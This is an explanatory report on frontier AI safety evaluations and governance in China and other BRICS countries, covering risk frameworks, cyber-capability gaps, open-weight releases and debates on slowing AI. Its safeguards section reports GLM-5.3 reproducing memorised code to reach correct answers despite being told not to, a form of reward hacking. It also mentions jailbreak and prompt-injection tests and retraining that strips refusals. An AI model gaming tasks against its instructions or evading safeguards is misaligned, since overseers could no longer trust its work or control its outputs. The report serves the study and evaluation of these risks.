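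A possible compromise is to require every version of a model to be honest and avoid serious harm, and let communities adapt the rest. This would fit Varshney's distinction between universal and particular duties. It would be hard to enforce on open models, because users could undo some of it with the kind of retraining that the Peking University group studied. Companies and communities would also have to agree on what to require of every version, starting with whether a doctor may tell a kind lie.

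## What do safety tests show about models from China and other BRICS countries?

A minimum standard of honesty and harmlessness is useful only if somebody can check that a model meets it. The most detailed public tests of BRICS models are of Chinese ones. In 2026, most of these tests put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones, and several found weaker safeguards against misuse. There is less evidence on deception and loss of control.

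### How the Shanghai framework places a model

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for developers to follow, and have since revised it. Developers who use the framework compare a model with a set of red lines and early-warning yellow lines.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as one red line for biology. Developers look for early signs of this with benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. If a model scores high, they also have to consider who could use it and in what setting, because a model available only to vetted hospital staff is less dangerous than the same model on a public website.

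The result puts the model in one of three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over access, and developers should suspend development or release of a red-zone model. Assigning a zone requires judgement, because a benchmark can show that a model knows a lot of virology but not that a novice could use it to make a virus.

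In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the framework to seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line in any area, or a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The finding on cyberattacks is now out of date because Chinese models have become much better at carrying them out.

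### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models over time in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It covers American and Chinese model families, including GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax. Broadly, its Risk Index combines tests of dangerous abilities with tests of safety, so greater ability raises the index and better safeguards lower it. A weak model with no safeguards could therefore score the same as a strong one that refuses most harmful requests.

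*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indices for GPT and Claude models stayed low. A record high can't fall, so it describes the worst model so far rather than the typical one. A 50% rise in the index also doesn't mean that a disaster is 50% more likely.

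In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A plausible reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of requests for help with poisons and teach a model to refuse them, but examples of a model hiding its intentions are much harder to collect.

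Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models became much more capable in 2026, but changes to the tests or scoring in the new version, if Concordia made any, could explain part of the rise. Concordia also has a working relationship with Z.ai, the developer of GLM, with which it wrote a framework for open-weight models.

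### CAICT's ratings

The state research institute CAICT has tested Chinese models since 2024. In July 2025 it published risk ratings for 15 models: nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. These were tests of coding models, so they provide little evidence about weapons or deception.

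CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT did not name the model. Most of its published results are anonymous, so a hospital choosing between two models can't use them to avoid the worse one. Companies volunteer their models for assessment and can receive a certificate, so they have little reason to submit a model they expect to do badly.

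In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and dangerous misuse to its benchmark. The first results that year covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter. The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, and it was unclear when it would publish results on loss of control.

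### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI isn't a neutral observer of Chinese progress, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on AI chips. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading US models. In 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

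CAISI's next major test, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the model's overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, which doesn't fit the idea of a steadily widening gap.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. PortBench is better evidence because no developer could have trained on it, but CAISI designed it and outsiders can't check the questions.

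Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only cyber ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and had them attempt long attacks on simulated company networks. It relies on American companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models, but its finding that Chinese models are catching up doesn't obviously make those companies look better.

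The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber benchmarks into an index. Barry used this index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to estimate how far behind the newer GLM-5.3 is.

| Tester | Chinese model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
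| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6–7 |

A model only months behind the leading models can still be much less capable if those models have just improved suddenly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, three months after American models' cyber skills improved sharply. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Leading American models scored 76.2%.

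Kimi K3 could still do serious damage. The British and American institutes tested it together on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organisations.

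Two later tests suggest a smaller gap. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for its own Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones. But the result is hard to dismiss as marketing, because Anthropic is also admitting that a cheaper competitor nearly matched one of its strongest models.

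In November the Israeli company A Security found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek found 93% of the flaws per run. This doesn't really contradict the government tests, because A Security ran every model inside its own four-agent system, included no Anthropic model, and tested finding flaws in websites, which is a different skill from breaking into a browser.

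### Do the safeguards hold?

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting around safeguards. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried made the model's agents follow an attacker's hidden instructions. But the model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. It also never refused on ten tasks that required it to build working attacks step by step.

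GLM-5.2 therefore seems to have learned to recognise criminal-sounding requests better than requests that would help a criminal. Refusing isn't always right, because security researchers build such attacks to prove that a flaw is real.

The American models had an advantage in CAISI's safeguard tests because CAISI left on the extra filters that their developers run around them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use on its website. The comparison is a fair test of what the public can get, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully.

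Irregular, a security company, later tested the published version of GLM-5.3 in 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In a finding closer to alignment, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, even though Irregular had explicitly told it not to. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the researchers considered this a form of reward hacking. They had also seen closed models rely on memorised code, so the behaviour isn't limited to models from Chinese developers.

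Graders of companies' safety practices also rank Chinese developers low. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D-minus. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C-plus and Google DeepMind a C, but Meta and xAI also got a D, so nationality doesn't fully explain the grades. The institute relies heavily on what companies publish, which favours firms that write long safety reports in English. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades only companies' written frameworks, and a company can write a good framework without following it. Both gradings predate the release decisions Z.ai and Moonshot made in 2026.

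### The case for open weights

Most of the leading Chinese models in these tests are open-weight, an approach the BRICS leaders have encouraged. The simplest argument for this approach is that it widens access. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 was among the top three models on one index and much cheaper to run than leading American models. A clinic with an unreliable internet connection could run a smaller open model on its own computer and keep patients' records on site.

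Another benefit is easier scrutiny. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai for permission, but to measure the full abilities of closed American models, it needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which only their developers can provide.

Open weights also protect users from a supplier's decisions. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's agents because stricter safeguards stopped American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

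The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), by contrast, argues that China distributes open-weight models to make other countries rely on them, and compares this with the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment. The committee wants Congress to support American alternatives, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The comparison with Huawei is weaker for downloaded models, because no supplier can withdraw them. But users would still depend on Chinese companies for the next version, and a model could contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

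In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that what matters is who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. This is a good answer to the worry that data will flow to China, but it doesn't address the worry that criminals will run the model on their own servers.

### The case against releasing them

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that existing rules aren't designed for models whose users can bypass the safeguards. Anthropic confirmed that this is possible with GLM-5.3 by weakening its refusals while leaving most of its other abilities intact. If a company finds a dangerous fault in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can quickly fix it for everyone. Published weights can't be recalled, so the developer of an open model can only release a new version, which users may not adopt.

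In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Concordia and Z.ai adapt the Shanghai framework to open-weight models. They want developers to test both the version they plan to publish and what a skilled attacker could make it do after modifying it. They also set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model, because developers can't rely on filters and account bans. Developers could publish green-zone models in full, release yellow-zone models in stages or only to approved users, and hold back red-zone models.

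The most durable protection they identify is removing hazardous material from the training data, since users can't reactivate knowledge a model never had. But someone could still give the model a dangerous document and ask for help with it. Filtering also seems less suited to cyberattacks than to biology, because good programmers need much of the same knowledge that helps attackers.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This is sensible for one release but can understate the total risk from a series. If each new model made attackers 5% more effective than the last, every release would look minor, but after ten releases attackers would be about 63% more effective. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest reviewing the cumulative trend periodically.

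Their decision to leave out loss of control is harder to defend. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But a developer would want to correct a fault like GLM-5.3's disobedience in Irregular's tests in every copy of the model, and open release makes that impossible. Even if open models are no more likely to misbehave, people have fewer ways to stop them when they do.

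### What Z.ai and Moonshot did

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting in August 2026. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.ai gave more people access through its own service, and finally it published the weights. Z.ai argued that defenders need open models too, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model.

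The delay gave defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. UK AISI similarly says the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. But the published model still refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, so the staged release postponed the risk more than it reduced it. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, present the release as a good example. An independent account of how many flaws the partners repaired during the delay would be much better evidence.

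Moonshot, by contrast, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights within eleven days. UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Concordia reported in late October that Moonshot was restricting Kimi's help with cyberattacks. Such restrictions can protect Moonshot's own service and future models, but they can't affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

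The Chinese government didn't prevent either company from publishing its weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials didn't consider the open release of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 an unacceptable risk. But Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that Beijing may introduce rules that vary with a model's risk. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, have proposed a permanent centre to assess open models by their capabilities and how widely they could spread. Moonshot might also need a licence to publish another model like Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters put it above the threshold in China's draft export controls.

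Staged release seems the better of the two approaches because it keeps most of the benefits of openness and makes developers test the model before the decision becomes permanent. But for models that can carry out serious attacks, there must be a real possibility that the last stage won't happen.

### Models from the UAE, India, Russia and Brazil

The British and American evaluations described here compare only Chinese and American models. They don't include Falcon from Abu Dhabi, Sber's GigaChat from Russia, Sarvam's models from India or Maritaca's Sabiá from Brazil. Government testers have limited time and concentrate on models near the frontier, where new dangers are most likely to appear first.

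Some developers test their own models. In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model, along with their own test results on how well it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get around its safeguards, and protects data. It did worst on cybersecurity and data protection. The developers deserve credit for publishing a weak result, but they chose the tests themselves.

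K2 Think is also a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the Peking University group's finding about retraining means that good test results for the original don't necessarily carry over. This is a problem for countries that build on foreign open models. For example, a company in Bengaluru that adapts a Chinese model to give medical advice in Hindi would have to test the adapted version again, in Hindi.

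## Where do these proposals agree with mainstream alignment research, and where do they differ?

Chinese and Western scientists agree on quite a lot about the most dangerous things AI systems might do, and they have signed several joint statements on these dangers. Governments and researchers disagree more about whether access to AI is part of safety, who should have authority over developers, and whether anyone should slow AI development. They don't always split into Western and non-Western sides on these questions.

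### What scientists have signed together

Senior scientists, mostly Chinese and Western, met four times between 2023 and 2025 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
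| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and research on how to verify it |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, signed the first three statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. He also took part in the Shanghai meeting with Geoffrey Hinton. Almost all the signatories from BRICS countries seem to be Chinese.

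Under the scientists' Venice proposal, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system won't cross the Beijing red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests that governments could enforce common standards by making market access depend on compliance. A company in Shanghai or California that skipped the tests might then lose its customers in Europe or Brazil.

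*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of over 100 researchers and officials, which Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua helped plan. The participants sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They also looked for work that rivals could share without giving up a competitive advantage. Because they agreed only on research priorities, nobody had to accept limits on the systems they build.

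In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Over 200 prominent people signed it, including some Chinese scientists. The signatories were individuals and organisations, so the call did not commit any BRICS government. In early December 2026 no agreement on red lines seemed close.

The broadest joint project is the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the evidence on advanced AI for governments. Twenty-nine countries nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Five are BRICS members (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the UAE), and Saudi Arabia and Nigeria also nominated experts. These seven were the only BRICS+ governments at the Bletchley summit, where world leaders commissioned the series. Russia, South Africa and the United States are not among the nominating countries.

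The nominees gave technical feedback and their panel doesn't endorse any policy, so a country's place on the list doesn't mean its government accepts the findings. Of the more than 30 writers, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI seems to be from an organisation based in a BRICS country. Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers. Kush Varshney, who proposed the dharma-based architecture, was an informal reviewer.

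### How much research, and how much of it is joint?

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly from a small base. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Chinese researchers published about six papers a month in mid-2023 and nearly 15 a month in the six months to May 2024. The next edition put the average at about 26 a month for the year to May 2025.

Concordia counted only papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied large models or AI for scientific research. This left out many safety papers on smaller models, so comparing its totals with another country's is fair only if the same filter is used for both. In 2024, alignment was the most common topic, while few papers dealt with how frontier models work internally.

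The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 40% of AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors and about 12% had Chinese authors. These are the best-known figures for shares by country, but most of the articles appeared before ChatGPT, and the Chinese share is probably higher now.

Nobody seems to have published a recent count of safety papers co-written by researchers from different blocs. The survey *AI Deception* had authors from Peking University and Oxford, but a few examples can't show whether such collaboration is becoming more common. The answer would also depend on whether laboratories are classified by location or ownership. A paper by Tsinghua and Microsoft Research Asia, which Concordia lists among China's main safety groups, would be purely Chinese by location but a Chinese-American collaboration by ownership.

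### Which risks come first?

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They say they did this to complement the UN's scientific panel, which takes a broader view. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which BRICS leaders and African researchers emphasise.

Chinese officials put nearly all AI risks in one list. The Carnegie Endowment notes that version 2.0 of China's safety framework added a discussion of falling demand for traditional labour. Bengio and colleagues also discuss jobs, and both documents cover loss of control. They differ most on ideology, which the Chinese framework treats as a security matter.

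Organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests the difference is partly between governments and everyone else. But most UN members are developing countries, so a ranking by governments will largely reflect those countries' priorities.

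### Is access part of safety?

The scientists in Venice described AI safety as a global public good, in the sense that everyone benefits when a laboratory prevents a disaster. Concordia AI reported that Premier Li Qiang, at the 2025 World AI Conference, promised support for capacity building in the Global South and said that AI itself should be an international public good, in the sense that everyone should be able to use it.

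India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that for the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and capable institutions, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. Xiao warns in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that barriers in the name of national security could hold back AI development worldwide. Chinese standards officials go furthest. According to OhmyNews, their criteria for trustworthy AI in version 3.0 of the framework include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

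Whether access makes people safer depends on what they get access to. A regulator in Lagos needs computing power, incident reports and permission to test a chatbot before she can check its safeguards in Yoruba. She doesn't need the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks, and publishing them would give criminals the same ability. Some cases are harder, such as Hugging Face's use of an open Chinese model to investigate a break-in, where defenders needed much the same tool as attackers. The BRICS leaders' call for wider access covers all these cases without distinguishing between them.

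### Who has authority over developers?

In the United States and Europe, safety practice developed mainly inside companies. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and that most such measures were still voluntary.

Chinese developers answer to the state. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie says that companies must run and submit a large battery of tests, which takes many hours of staff time, most of it spent on political and social content. But he thinks that if the Communist Party came to see dangerous cyber abilities as a threat comparable to banned content, the system could handle them about as smoothly as any country could.

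The contrast with the United States has also weakened. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Sheehan's host, Jordan Schneider, believes that American developers now effectively need government approval to release a frontier model, even though no law sets up a licensing system.

State authority makes it easier to stop a company, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else learns why. If officials in Beijing ordered a laboratory to shut down a model that had deceived its testers, and kept the reason secret, a company in Bengaluru training a similar model would have no warning. Kendra Schaefer thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information after a major AI incident, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

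The IDAIS scientists propose that each government supervise its own developers and that independent experts verify the results. The plan would need independent verification because rival governments won't trust each other's reports. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for states to support research on such verification.

### Should anyone slow down?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it. They wanted the world to have the option of a pause, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

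The best-documented reactions from China and India came after Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his own essay on pacing in September, and they respond to him more than to the employees. This matters because he tied the pace to the American lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. With a six-month lead, American companies could take up to six extra months for safety work before unrestrained Chinese developers passed them. Amodei therefore wants the largest possible lead, which in practice means tighter controls on what China can buy.

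That offer is unattractive to Beijing. China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argue that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. Qi was writing for the state-run Global Times, which had good reason to pick experts who held that view. Even so, Amodei's words support part of the charge. The charge is weaker against the employees, who asked for an international effort and said nothing about keeping a lead.

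The US government also rejected a slowdown. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, and before he met Xi in September he wrote that both of them wanted to leave AI where it was. The two governments were closer to each other on this question than to the leaders of American AI labs who wanted to slow down.

Senior Chinese researchers gave more detailed answers at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Those risks are quite close to what worried the employees.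 Gao had also discussed a wide range of risks from AGI at a Shanghai forum in July 2024, as Concordia AI reported at the time, so in 2026 he was objecting to a general slowdown, not to the idea that AI is dangerous.

Xue Lan, who moderated the Hong Kong session, raised the serious problem for this position that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If a developer discovers only after training that a model can rewrite its goals, a rule against such models comes too late, and the developer needed to slow down earlier.

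Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison arguably supports more restraint than he wants, because regulators must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, regardless of market demand.

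India objected for a different reason. Sources in the IT ministry saw no need to pause because India was "not at the frontier end of it", according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They were concerned about safety and said the ministry was tightening the existing rules on reporting cyber incidents, which already cover AI agents that exceed their tasks. In CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*, Ravi Venkatesan of the Institute for Human Flourishing adds that restraint in India would only keep Indian firms and workers from sharing the gains, since foreign companies would still sell AI there.

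These are good reasons for India to continue its work on farming and health applications, which nobody was asking it to slow, but they don't settle whether India should support international limits on the most powerful models. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, argues that it should. He proposes a temporary pause that outsiders can verify, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed capability thresholds that would trigger more tests or a halt. He also insists that a pause must not protect the lead of American and Chinese companies. This is an opinion column, not Indian policy, but it gives a reason for pausing that American supporters rarely stress. He argues that people in countries without frontier laboratories will have to absorb the disruption, so they should have a say before it happens.

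### Is catastrophic risk a Western preoccupation?

Some critics say that catastrophic risk is a Western worry that draws attention away from harms people already suffer. The authorship and narrower scope of the *International AI Safety Report* give them some support. Okolo and Raji argue that Western dominance of AI governance sidelines other countries' priorities. Bengio and colleagues themselves estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with over half in some countries. For people without access to AI, that lack of access may well be a more pressing problem than a model that resists shutdown.

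People in China, as well as in the West, worry about losing control of AI. In June 2026 Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. At Davos in January 2024, he said there were red lines that AI must not cross. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* presents the views of three prominent Chinese scientists, including the heads of state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and calls it silly to assume that China has no such debate. There is less evidence of this concern outside China, though Kenya's ILINA researchers and India's guidelines have also raised the risk.

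It is harder to judge whether this concern crowds out others. Critics would need to show that money or staff moved away from present harms, and in China the opposite seems closer to the truth, because most compliance testing is about content. Some work also addresses both kinds of risk. Testing whether a chatbot's safeguards hold in Swahili, for example, can reveal that it helps with bioweapons as well as fraud. The criticism is strongest for small countries. A regulator with five technical staff can't both investigate biased lending software and evaluate frontier models, and if foreign donors pay only for the model evaluations, people refused loans may be worse off.

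### Is non-Western safety talk a bid for influence?

The opposite suspicion is common in Washington. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States and China will eventually need to cooperate against catastrophic risks, but that China has little willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments, according to *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* in Hürriyet Daily News. WAICO does little to ease that doubt because it has no known power over developers. In Lin and Chen's Global Times interview, *From digital to embodied intelligence*, Gong Ke presents China's governance plans as public goods for the whole world, which is clearly diplomacy.

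But a wish for influence doesn't explain much of the research. The Peking University group found that a little retraining can undo alignment, which is awkward for a country whose companies gain goodwill by giving models away. A researcher who only wanted to promote Chinese AI would be unlikely to have published that finding. Indian officials played down their country's role when they said it was not at the frontier.

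A safety concern can be sincere even when the people raising it also want influence. African researchers openly want more say over systems that others build, and they need it to fix the failures they find. Amodei wants both a safer pace and a larger American lead. Dismissing Chinese warnings for mixed motives while accepting Amodei's would be inconsistent.

At the 2024 forum in Shanghai, Sheehan recommended "safety in parallel", in which each country strengthens safety at home while experts exchange good practices, before leaders attempt a formal agreement. This can avoid part of the problem of trust, because it helps even if neither side believes the other's promises.

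A warning would be better evidence of sincerity if it embarrassed the country giving it. Gong wants China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report to each other. The two countries' senior negotiators, Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on the subject at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. If China used the new incident channel to report a dangerous failure in one of its own models, McGuire's doubts would be much harder to defend.
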